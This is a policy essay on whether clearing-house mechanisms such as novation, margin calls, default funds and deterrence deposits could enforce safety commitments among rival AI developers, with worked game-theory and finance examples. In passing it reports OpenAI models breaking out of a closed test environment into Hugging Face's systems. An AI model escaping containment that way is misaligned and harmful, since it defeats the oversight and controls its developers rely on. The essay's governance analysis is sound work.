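# Central clearing and margin calls as a way to enforce safety promises between rival AI developers

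## Safety promises between rival AI developers, and what a clearing house does

A clearing house, or central counterparty, is a financial institution that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer in a market, so it must honour the contract with both. It takes collateral from each side at the start and demands more from a side whose position worsens. People who trade wheat, oil or interest-rate contracts therefore only have to trust the clearing house, and can deal with strangers without asking whether those strangers will still be solvent in six months.

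The companies that build the most capable AI models also have trouble trusting one another. Their leaders have said in public that development should be slower and more careful, but each has reason to fear being the only one to act on this. They might offer one another a *safety promise*, which is a developer's undertaking to its rivals to test, safeguard, delay or refrain under stated conditions. A *breach* is a failure to keep that promise, whether or not anyone detects it. Central clearing of safety promises would place a clearing house like the wheat market's between the developers, and it would hold some of their money.

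### What the developers have promised so far

The current round of promises began on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement had 1,324 signatories when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. A week before it was published, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

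The statement has many signatories but commits them to little. They write that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. They do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. In early September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws made a more definite request in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

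*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) set out three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wrote that the second step needs the whole industry, and that some useful forms of it are legally difficult without government support.

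Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with his essay within the day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. These replies were not promises, though Altman came closest to making one when he said that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Nobody specified how slowly companies should go or what would happen to one that went faster. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, and wrote that if they did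 not, their appeal would look like an attempt to capture the regulator.

Amodei himself argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. So even if the American firms kept their agreement perfectly, it could provide only a limited delay unless China joined.

The first document with company signatures came on 29 September: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed it. Nvidia is there chiefly as the maker of the chips on which the others train their models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers. A company should have

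- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into systems they have no business in;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees to it that the company fixes the faults.

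The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism behind it. "Morally binding" is Trump's phrase. He also told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get inside such complex models, which is a fair point but an odd one to make when signing an accord that relies on outside auditors.

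Deadlines followed on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported from the White House's statement that each of the six companies is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. An outsider can easily check most of these promises, because they are promises to have a team, an auditor or a document. Checking whether the controls work is harder, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing that work.

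None of these texts specifies a penalty, and none gives a developer the right to enforce a rival's commitments. If one signatory of the accord hired no auditor, the other five would have no claim against it.

Anthropic's record suggests how such a promise fails. Earlier in 2026 the company abandoned a safety guarantee it had attached to new model releases. Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the explanation that, with AI advancing so rapidly, unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark thinks the same pressure led OpenAI to shorten its safety testing before release.

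Anthropic then made a new unilateral commitment in September and kept it. By November, the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The difference is probably due mostly to how much each commitment hurts the developer's business. Evaluators are a nuisance and a risk to trade secrets, but they need not delay a model by even a week, whereas a guarantee about releases can delay one by months while customers go elsewhere. If this explanation is right, enforcement is needed only for promises that would seriously hurt a developer's business, because developers will make the others on their own.

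### The dilemma behind the promises

Game theorists call this predicament the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI developers. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to hold back their next model until it passes an agreed set of safety tests. Each can keep the promise or breach it. The numbers in the table are invented, and only their order matters for the dilemma. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

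| | B keeps | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by breaching, because breaching gives it the market to itself for a while. If B breaches, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by breaching. A therefore does better to breach whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so they finish with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Talking beforehand, or shaking hands at the White House, does not change the payoffs in the table if breaking the promise carries no penalty.

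A credible promise has to change the numbers. Suppose that each developer has deposited money with a third party, and that a developer which breaches forfeits 3 units of it:

| | B keeps | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaches** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps its promise, A now earns 3 by keeping its own and 2 by breaching. If B breaches, A earns 0 by keeping its promise and −2 by breaching. The forfeit has to exceed the most A could gain by breaching without it, which in this example is 2 (5 minus 3). A's choice is the same whether the third party passes the money to B or puts it in a common fund, because A loses 3 units either way. The example assumes that the third party catches every breach and never punishes a developer that kept its word, but neither assumption is safe with AI models.

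The numbers in the first table may be wrong. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer that took this risk seriously in its own models would put less than 5 in the cell where it races ahead alone, because its lead might end in a disaster that harms it too. If that figure falls to 2, A prefers to keep its promise as long as B does, and breaches only if it fears that B will. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, and it requires good information about what the rival is doing rather than a penalty.

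The public evidence does not settle which of the two games the developers are playing. Anthropic said it dropped its guarantee because competitors were pressing on, which would be a sensible response in either game. The July signatories cited "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported, which is also consistent with both. Different developers may also face different payoffs, because a company that is two years behind has less to lose from a reckless gamble than the leader has. A forfeit would help in either game, so there is a case for having one. But if most developers are in an assurance game, nearly all the benefit would come from the inspections rather than the money.

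Amodei's own answer to the dilemma, which he calls the "Race to the Top", relies on reputation rather than forfeits or treaties. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out, and he reports in the November essay that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In terms of the table, reputation reduces the payoff from a breach. This plausibly works for practices that a job candidate can see, but Anthropic gave up its guarantee on releases despite having the reputation.

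A promise can also hold if A and B face the same choice every few months, because each can answer a breach with one of its own, and the threat of this may deter both. This works only if breaches are discovered quickly and no single breach can decide the contest. Both conditions seem doubtful here. Amodei's first reason for pacing is that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI. A small lead could then compound, and a developer that believes this may expect any retaliation to come too late to matter.

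### One futures trade, from deal to settlement

Commodity traders have long faced a version of this problem, and they solve it with clearing. The example below follows one trade, with invented figures, to show what a clearing house does.

On a Monday in September a miller agrees to buy 5,000 bushels of wheat from a grain merchant at $6.00 a bushel, or $30,000 in all, for delivery in December. This is a futures contract: a deal on an exchange that fixes today the price of something the seller will deliver later. Each side has a motive to walk away. If wheat is cheaper by December the miller would rather buy elsewhere, and if it is dearer the merchant would rather sell elsewhere. Suppose that both are *members* of the clearing house, which means that they deal with it directly, post collateral and share in its losses. (Most real traders go through a bank or broker that is a member.)

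Once the exchange has matched the two, the clearing house replaces their one contract with two, which lawyers call *novation*. The miller now buys from the clearing house, and the merchant sells to it. The miller no longer has a claim on the merchant, and no reason to care whether the merchant goes bankrupt. The clearing house makes no bet on wheat, because it receives on one contract whatever it owes on the other, as long as both members meet their obligations.

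Because the clearing house is now a party to every contract, it can also offset what a member owes against what the member is owed, which is called *netting*. If the miller sold 2,000 of the bushels to a bakery through the same clearing house, only the remaining 3,000 would be at risk. Suppose, though, that the miller keeps all 5,000.

Both members post *initial margin*, in this example $1,800 each, as collateral to cover the loss their default could cause. The clearing house sets the amount by estimating how far the price might move in the few days between a member's last payment and someone else taking over its contracts. It prefers cash and government bonds. Shares in the miller's own company would be poor collateral because they would lose value just when the miller got into trouble, a danger called *wrong-way risk*.

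On Tuesday evening December wheat closes at $5.80, 20 cents a bushel below the price the miller has agreed to pay. The miller's position has lost $1,000 and the merchant's has gained the same amount. The clearing house collects the $1,000 from the miller and pays it to the merchant. This payment, called *variation margin*, settles each day's gains and losses so that losses don't build up unseen until December. The demand for the money is a *margin call*, and it falls due within hours or days. A member that misses it is in *default*, which is the clearing house's formal finding that the member has failed to perform or to meet a call.

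Usually the contract runs to its end without trouble. Suppose wheat recovers to $6.30 by then. The miller has received a net $1,500 in variation margin over the life of the contract. It buys the wheat at the market price of $31,500, so its net cost is the $30,000 agreed in September. The clearing house returns both deposits.

But suppose that on Wednesday wheat falls again, to $5.50, and the miller cannot pay the $1,500 that the clearing house calls for. The clearing house declares a default but still pays the merchant the $1,500 it owes. It is also committed to buying wheat in December that it has no use for, so it offers the miller's side of the contract to its other members. By the time one of them takes it, on Friday, the price has fallen to $5.30, and the delay has cost the clearing house another $1,000, bringing its loss to $2,500.

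The rules set in advance whose money absorbs that loss, and in what order. This arrangement, called the *default waterfall*, includes the *default fund*, a pool that all members pay into in case a defaulter's own collateral runs out.

| Order | Whose money | Pays | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The miller's initial margin | $1,800 | $700 |
| 2 | The miller's own share of the default fund | $200 | $500 |
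| 3 | A slice of the clearing house's capital | $100 | $400 |
| 4 | The other members' shares of the default fund | $400 | $0 |

The merchant gets its money on time and may never learn that the miller failed. Members who never traded with the miller have paid $400 toward the loss, so they have a reason to press for strict margins and to care whom the clearing house admits. Sharing losses also creates *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the loss and cannot see what one does. The clearing house uses the defaulter's money first partly to limit that tendency.

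### From wheat to AI models

The procedure depends on a visible price. Everyone could see what December wheat cost on Tuesday evening, so the miller had no grounds to dispute the $1,000. The default was also clear, because the money either arrived or didn't. And when the miller defaulted, another buyer's money was just as good to the merchant.

Unlike a traded contract, a promise to hold a model back until it passes its tests has no market price that falls when the developer starts cutting corners. Rivals mostly cannot see when this happens. If the developer releases a dangerous model early, the clearing house could pay the others some money, but it could not buy the promised delay on the market.

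Researchers and policy writers have published related proposals, but none is a worked-out plan for an institution that takes over safety promises by novation, calls margin on them and spreads the loss when a member fails. Mark proposes a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Member companies and independent directors would sit on its board, and a government agency would oversee it. The body could impose safety requirements before release, such as having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which developers pause together based on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Other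 proposals would have developers insure one another, share liability for accidents or post bonds. A clearing house for AI safety is, for now, a thought experiment based on financial mechanisms. It is unclear whether those mechanisms would still work when the thing promised is a property of an AI model, which has no listed price and which the other members can hardly observe.

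## What a central party could guarantee about a safety promise

A clearing house can honour a wheat contract after a member fails because it can buy the wheat from someone else. How much of its guarantee carries over to a promise about an AI model depends on how much of it needs a market rather than just money and a rulebook.

### The guarantee at work: Lehman's swaps

Banks clear interest-rate swaps the same way traders clear wheat futures. In a swap, one bank pays a fixed rate of interest on a sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. After novation, every position the clearing house has with one member offsets a position with another. Rehlon and Nixon call this a matched book in their paper *Central counterparties*.

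Netting then reduces the sums at risk. In an example from Rehlon and Nixon, Bank A owes Bank C £8 million, C owes Bank B £10 million, and B owes A £6 million. Without clearing, B could lose £10 million if C collapsed. With clearing, B's claim and debt are both with the clearing house, which owes B only the £4 million difference. A and C each pay in £2 million.

When a member fails, the clearing house's contracts no longer offset each other, and it has to restore the balance. The best-known case is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in September 2008 with $9 trillion of swaps at the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet, now LCH. The $9 trillion was the sum on which the banks calculated interest, and was far more than anyone stood to lose. The portfolio held 66,390 trades in five currencies, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully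 resolved* (2008). The clearing house declared the default at 09:15 on Monday 15 September, and by 09:40 six traders on loan from member banks had begun to hedge, as de Terán (2008) reported in Financial News. They hedged by entering new contracts that would gain if Lehman's positions lost. Between 24 September and 3 October the clearing house auctioned the hedged portfolios, one for each currency, and the winning banks took Lehman's place in the contracts.

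Lehman had posted about $2 billion of initial margin against these swaps. The whole operation used 35% of it, or roughly $700 million, according to *The Lehman Case* by CCP Global, the clearing houses' trade body. LCH did not use its default fund. Firms that had dealt with Lehman directly filed claims of $51 billion and waited four years for the first payment, according to a speech by Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England (*Central clearing and resolution*, 2018). The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of clearing, because clearing houses mostly accept standardised contracts, which are easier to value and sell. Clearing houses have also failed, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987.

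Still, LCH did what it had promised, because other banks could hold Lehman's swaps just as well as Lehman had. De Terán notes that to join the swap service, a dealer also had to agree to commit staff to the hedging and auctions and to take on a defaulter's risk. But LCH struggled to get information. In Lehman's futures business, it could not tell the bank's own positions from those of its clients, and Lehman's traders were not answering their phones. The records that LCH's staff finally got on the Monday night were coded print-outs. The clearing house lost about 36 hours this way, even though it already knew the terms and market price of every contract.

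### A specimen contract for five developers

We can test the same functions on AI safety with an example in which the developers, the terms and the sum of money are all invented. Five developers, A to E, have the following contract between each pair.

1. The contract covers any model that scores at or above a level L on an agreed evaluation of its ability to do AI research and carry out cyberattacks unaided.
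2. A developer will not use such a model internally until an outside evaluator confirms that three safeguards are in place and work when tested: monitoring of the model's actions, a rehearsed shutdown procedure, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
3. Running the model in an isolated environment in order to evaluate it does not count as use.
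4. The promise lasts for one year, and both developers make it on the same terms.
5. A developer in default owes the other $100 million.

The contract concerns internal use because rivals can see a release, but a developer could use an unreleased model to work on its successor for months without outsiders knowing. The third term is unavoidable because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, but it leaves a gap. The models that got into Hugging Face's systems in July broke out of a closed test environment, so this contract might not have covered them.

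The specimen promise has the same form as the "if-then commitments" in developers' published safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines these as conditional protocols that trigger specific responses when models reach predefined capability thresholds. But the specimen is stricter than most of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a policy of halting development when their safeguards fell short. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision almost entirely to xAI.

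Those frameworks are also promises that each developer makes alone. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the developers' commitments, suggests a conditional commitment for measures that would burden a developer and be ineffective if it took them alone. Each developer would commit to act if it is assured that all the others will too, and would explain what counts as assurance. This would keep a company from pausing alone and losing years of work without making the world safer, which *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns could happen.

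The second term is the weak point. *Clearinghouses for Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (Baker, 2016) quotes two lawyers as saying that a derivative can refer to practically "anything that can be quantified and objectively verified". A score on an agreed test probably qualifies, but whether a safeguard works is much more a matter of judgment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the view of the British government's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The evaluator in the specimen therefore confirms only that the safeguards exist and passed their tests.

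### Ten contracts into five

Five developers form ten pairs, so they need ten contracts if they deal with one another directly. Novation replaces each contract with two, one between the clearing house and each party, which makes twenty. Each developer then has four identical contracts with the clearing house, and merging those four into one leaves five in total.

| Without a clearing house | With a clearing house |
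|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–D, B–E, C–D, C–E, D–E | A–clearing house, B–clearing house, C–clearing house, D–clearing house, E–clearing house |

A sixth developer would need five more contracts on the left and one on the right. The arrangement on the right would also give every developer the same terms and evaluator, which is useful because these terms are so open to argument.

In its new contract, A promises the clearing house to hold back any model that lacks the safeguards. In return, the clearing house promises A that B, C, D and E will do the same. The clearing house has no models of its own, so it cannot keep this promise on their behalf if they break it.

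The clearing house's book also no longer matches quite as it did for swaps. A can satisfy all four rivals with one act, holding back a model, but if A breaches, all four have a claim. The clearing house is covered only if its single contract with A makes A liable for the whole $400 million.

### What netting can and cannot cancel

Netting is the usual economic case for central clearing, and economists have worked out when it reduces exposure. A clearing house that handles only one class of contract lets each firm offset its positions in that class across all its partners, but the firm can no longer offset them against its other contracts with each partner. Duffie and Zhu (2009) give an example in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* Dealer A could lose $100 million if B defaults on credit derivatives, while B could lose $150 million if A defaults on interest-rate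 swaps. If the two are netted, the most either dealer could lose is $50 million. If the credit derivatives move to a clearing house, that rises to $150 million.

Their model has N dealers and K classes of contract. The amount one dealer stands to lose to another in one class is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it is independent of the amounts for other pairs and classes. A negative amount means the other dealer is exposed. The expected loss, counting negative values as zero, is σ/√(2π).

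Without clearing, a dealer nets all K classes with each of its N − 1 partners. The sum of K independent amounts has a standard deviation of σ√K, so the dealer's total expected exposure, in units of σ/√(2π), is

(N − 1)√K.

With one class cleared, the dealer nets the remaining K − 1 classes with each partner, and nets the cleared class across all N − 1 partners at the clearing house. Its exposure becomes

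(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1).

Clearing helps if the second amount is smaller than the first. Dividing both by √(N − 1) and rearranging gives

√K − √(K − 1) > 1/√(N − 1).

The left side equals 1/(√K + √(K − 1)), so the condition is the same as √K + √(K − 1) < √(N − 1). Moving √K to the right and squaring both sides leaves 2√K√(N − 1) < N, and therefore

K < N²/(4(N − 1)).

For five firms the limit is 25/16, or about 1.56, so clearing lowers exposure, from 4 to 2, if the firms have only one class of contract with one another. If they have two classes and clear one, exposure rises from 5.66 to 6. With two equal classes, clearing one lowers exposure only if there are at least seven firms.

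For classes of any size, Duffie and Zhu show that clearing one class among N firms helps only if its expected exposure is more than 2√(N − 1)/(N − 2) times that of all the other classes combined. For five firms this is 4/3, so the cleared class's expected exposure would have to be more than a third larger than that of all the others combined. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* later extended the analysis to more general networks and also found that clearing raises exposures when a few dealers trade in relatively many classes. In the published version of Duffie and Zhu (2011), clearing different classes in separate clearing houses always leaves firms more exposed than clearing them together.

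Five developers are very few by this standard. If they made one another several kinds of promise, such as on testing, security and accident reporting, and netted the compensation, they would do better to clear all the promises in one place or clear none. But the model fits their case badly because it assumes that when A is exposed to B, B is not exposed to A. With safety promises, either developer could breach, so both are exposed at once.

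The misfit is worse for the promises themselves. Suppose A owes the clearing house 5,000 bushels of wheat and the clearing house owes A 5,000 bushels for delivery on the same day. They can cancel the two debts, and neither side loses anything. Now suppose A and B have each promised the other to hold back an unsafeguarded model. These promises are identical and run in opposite directions, so netting would cancel them too, leaving both developers free to use their models. The rulebook would have to exclude such promises from netting so that each side remains fully bound.

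The central party could still guarantee payment, but netting the payments creates a hazard. If all five developers breach, each owes $400 million and is owed $400 million by the others, so nobody pays anything. Each developer still has good reason to keep its promise, because doing so saves it $400 million whatever the others do. But if all five found the promise inconvenient, they could drop it together for free, and the people their models might harm are not parties to the contract. Paying the forfeits to an outside recipient, such as a fund for safety research, would close this loophole, though the rivals would then get no compensation.

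### When a developer breaks its promise

LCH replaced Lehman with other banks. *Margins as Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Kubitza and Oehmke, 2026) explains why a replacement has to take over before a contract matures. While the final payment is uncertain, an outsider may take on the risk for a price, but once the payment is due, a replacement would want to be paid at least the full amount. Replacement also requires outsiders with enough resources to take over the contracts.

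Neither condition helps if A has started using its model without the safeguards. No other firm can hold back A's model, and B delaying its own for an extra six months would not make A's safer. Replacement could work for a promise to share out a fixed total. For example, if the five had agreed to a joint cap on computing power and A exceeded its share, the clearing house could pay B to use less. Hedging also fails, because no market offers a contract that pays out when A's shutdown procedure turns out not to work. The clearing house can fall back on money, releasing the other developers from their promises, or an enforced stop.

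A clearing house is best at paying money, which it can do within days. The payment compensates rivals for the customers they lost by waiting. Because that loss would be hard to prove, the specimen fixes a sum in advance. The public gets nothing from the payment, and a rich developer may decide to break the promise and pay. *Who Can Say No?* quotes an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and $400 million is small by comparison. The sum needed to deter a breach has to be calculated separately.

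Releasing the others costs the clearing house nothing, and the threat of it might deter a breach. The economist Li Gan has worked out when such a threat is credible, in a model of two countries rather than firms (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*). Both have paused, one secretly resumes, and the other finds out in time. Restarting is worth its while if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a catastrophe when one country advances and when both do. Z is the value of strategic control, and χ is the share of it that restarting recovers. Developing costs c and pausing costs d. Y is the value the country puts on surviving, apart from control. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the country restarts. If Y rose from 1 to more than 3 and nothing else changed, it would stay paused. The threat to restart is therefore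 least believable from whoever fears a catastrophe most, and a cautious developer in B's position might not restart even if it were free to.

A release also has to come quickly. In the same example, a 32% chance of discovering a breach in time is enough to cancel its expected gain. But the time available shrinks because computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that starts out six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it breaches at once, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 if it waits two. If it has as much computing power as the leader and breaches at once, it needs only 4.4 months. American developers are probably more alike than the two countries in the model's baseline, which would leave them less time. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months.

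Releasing the other members from their promise makes the world less safe, even when the release is timely. The contract was meant to prevent five developers from using unsafeguarded models, but once one of them does, this remedy lets the other four do the same. In the illustration, the probability of a catastrophe is 10% when both countries pause and 40% when both advance. The remedy would also let the least careful member end the agreement for everyone.

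Releasing B from its promise when A breaches also conflicts with novation. Under novation, the merchant's contract is with the clearing house, not the miller, so the merchant must deliver the wheat even if the miller has gone bankrupt. Developers want their duties to depend on one another's conduct, since each is willing to hold back only if the others do. A rulebook could provide for this, but then the clearing house would be coordinating the developers without guaranteeing anything. Alternatively, the clearing house could hold B to its promise after A's breach and pay B for the disadvantage. That would be a real guarantee and safer, but I doubt B would sign it.

 

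An enforced stop comes closest to what A promised. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which states would ensure that a model's development paused if public safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. They also review proposals for cloud companies to refuse service to unlicensed developers. A clearing house has no such powers, but A could agree in advance that its cloud provider may cut it off when the clearing house gives notice. This would work poorly against developers that own their data centres, as Google and Meta do. Cutting off all of A's computing power would also hurt customers who use its older, permitted models, and it would not undo anything the model had already done, including any work on its successor.

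### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a different use of a stop. Felstead (2025) summarises its five steps in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. Researchers then investigate and put precautions in place. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds.

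Coordinated pausing requires B to stop when A's model fails a test, whereas the release remedy frees B from its promise when A breaks its own. The two are compatible because they respond to different events. A failed test need not be anyone's fault, and if A's model has a dangerous ability, B's next model may well have it too. The five steps of coordinated pausing include no penalty for a developer that doesn't pause, so the scheme gives a clearing house a conditional promise to enforce but doesn't specify how to enforce it.

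Alaga and Schuett offer four versions of their pausing scheme: voluntary pausing under public pressure, a contract among the developers, separate contracts with one shared auditor, and a legal requirement. The shared auditor most closely resembles a clearing house, because each developer contracts only with the auditor, so five developers would need five contracts. But the auditor only tests models and passes on the results, and owes the other developers nothing if one of them ignores those results. Felstead sees considerable antitrust risk in the contract among developers and a somewhat better legal argument for the shared auditor. The scheme might tempt a developer that has fallen behind to fail a test on purpose, because the failure would halt the leaders as well.

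### What a clearing house adds to an escrow account

Escrow is much simpler and could do a good deal of this. The developers would deposit money with a trustee, who would pay it out on conditions they had agreed in writing. All five could sign a single agreement, so they would not need novation to replace the ten contracts.

| Function | Trustee with an escrow account | What a clearing house adds |
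|---|---|---|
| Hold deposits and pay them out after a breach | Yes | Nothing |
| Apply the same terms to all five | Yes, in one agreement | Nothing |
| Net the compensation | Yes, if the agreement provides for it | Little |
| Release the others, or tell a cloud provider to stop service | Yes, on an outside ruling | Perhaps its own procedure for ruling |
| Replace the developer that failed | No | Nothing |
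| Pay more than the defaulter deposited | No | A guarantee from its capital and the default fund |
| Raise the deposit as risk grows | Only on someone else's instructions | Staff and standing authority to set the amount |

With five members, the guarantee beyond the deposit, which looks like the main advantage, is largely an illusion. Suppose A has deposited $150 million and owes its four rivals $100 million each. A trustee would divide the deposit and give each of them $37.5 million. A clearing house would pay each the full $100 million, but would have to find the other $250 million. If it took this equally from the four rivals' shares of the default fund, each would lose $62.5 million and be left with a net $37.5 million, the same as under the trustee. The loss can't be spread as it was in the wheat market, where members who had never dealt with the miller helped to cover the merchant's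 loss, because here every other member is a victim of the breach. Only money from outside, such as the clearing house's own capital or an insurer's, would make the guarantee worth more than the deposit.

A clearing house has a more solid advantage over a trustee when the deposit needs to be raised. A trustee can collect another $50 million from A only on occasions that the developers foresaw and wrote into the agreement before signing. A clearing house can judge for itself that A's position has worsened and demand the money by the next day, but it needs some way to tell, before any breach, that A has become more likely to commit one.

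## How much collateral would deter a breach

In financial markets, a clearing house sets a member's initial deposit by estimating how much it could lose if the member defaulted. To deter a developer from cheating, it would have to estimate how much the developer could gain by doing so, which is much harder.

### How clearing houses set initial margin

Initial margin covers the price moves between a member's last payment and the sale of its contracts. Clearing houses calculate it from past prices and current positions, and they do so at least daily, according to CCP12's *Primer on Initial Margin* (2025), a guide from their trade body. In its simplest form the calculation is

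initial margin = z × σ × √h × value of the position.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily percentage change in price, and h is the number of days it takes to close the position. The square root appears because ups and downs on different days partly cancel. The factor z depends on how sure the clearing house wants to be. If price changes follow a bell curve, z = 2.33 covers 99% of outcomes. (Real prices have more extreme days than a bell curve allows, so clearing houses often use the record of past changes directly.)

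If σ is 1.8% and closing the position takes two days, the deposit on the miller's $30,000 wheat contract would be 2.33 × 0.018 × √2 × $30,000, or about $1,780, which the clearing house might round up to the $1,800 that the miller posted. That covers a fall of 36 cents a bushel. In the example, wheat fell 50 cents between the miller's last payment and the sale of its contract, so this was one of the rare cases in which the deposit was too small.

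The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), the Australian version of that year's international standard, requires margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated outcomes between the last collection and the close-out. It also calls for higher margin where price data are less timely or reliable. For derivatives that dealers trade with one another off an exchange, such as Lehman's swaps, the European rules in *Chapter VI Margins* require 99.5% coverage over at least five business days, which would raise the miller's deposit to about $3,110. They also require a price record that spans at least the latest 12 months and includes periods of stress.

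In May, CPMI-IOSCO (2026), the international committees of central banks and securities regulators behind the 2012 standard, proposed changes to their guidance on margin and to what clearing houses disclose about it. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *CPMI IOSCO consult on updated guidance and public disclosures* (2026), the committees do not intend the changes to add standards, so the 99% minimum stands.

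Clearing houses set initial margin to cover losses, not to punish, but it still deters default. If a miller has agreed to buy wheat at a fixed price and the market price falls by 20 cents, walking away would save him the same amount it would cost the clearing house. A deposit that covers the loss therefore also removes the incentive to default. The clearing house also knows at once when a payment is missed. Safety promises lack both advantages, because a developer that skips its safeguards may gain far more or far less than its rivals lose, and the breach may go undetected.

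### The deterrence condition

Let G be the developer's net gain from a breach, before any loss of collateral. It includes extra sales and faster research, minus damage to the developer's reputation and the risk of an accident that hurts the developer. Let M be the collateral at stake, q the chance that a breach leads to forfeiture, and f the chance that an honest member wrongly forfeits its collateral. All four apply to the one-year term of the specimen contract.

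A developer that breaches can expect to end up with G − qM. One that keeps its promise can expect −fM, because it may lose its deposit by mistake. It does at least as well by complying if −fM ≥ G − qM, or

G ≤ (q − f)M.

The smallest deposit that deters a breach is M = G/(q − f), where G is the developer's gain from the breach, q is the probability that it forfeits the deposit if it breaches, and f is the probability that it forfeits if it doesn't. Wrongful forfeitures raise the required deposit because a developer that may lose its money anyway has less reason to keep its promise. If q equals f, a breach doesn't make forfeiture more likely, so no deposit is large enough. In the wheat market, q is close to 1 and f is close to 0, so M only needs to be about as large as G.

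The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars, with G = 2 throughout. The last two columns show what membership costs an honest developer each year, assuming that money on deposit earns 4 percentage points less than the developer could earn by using it.

| q | f | Deposit needed (M) | Cost of tying up M | Expected wrongful forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
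| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No deposit is enough | – | – |

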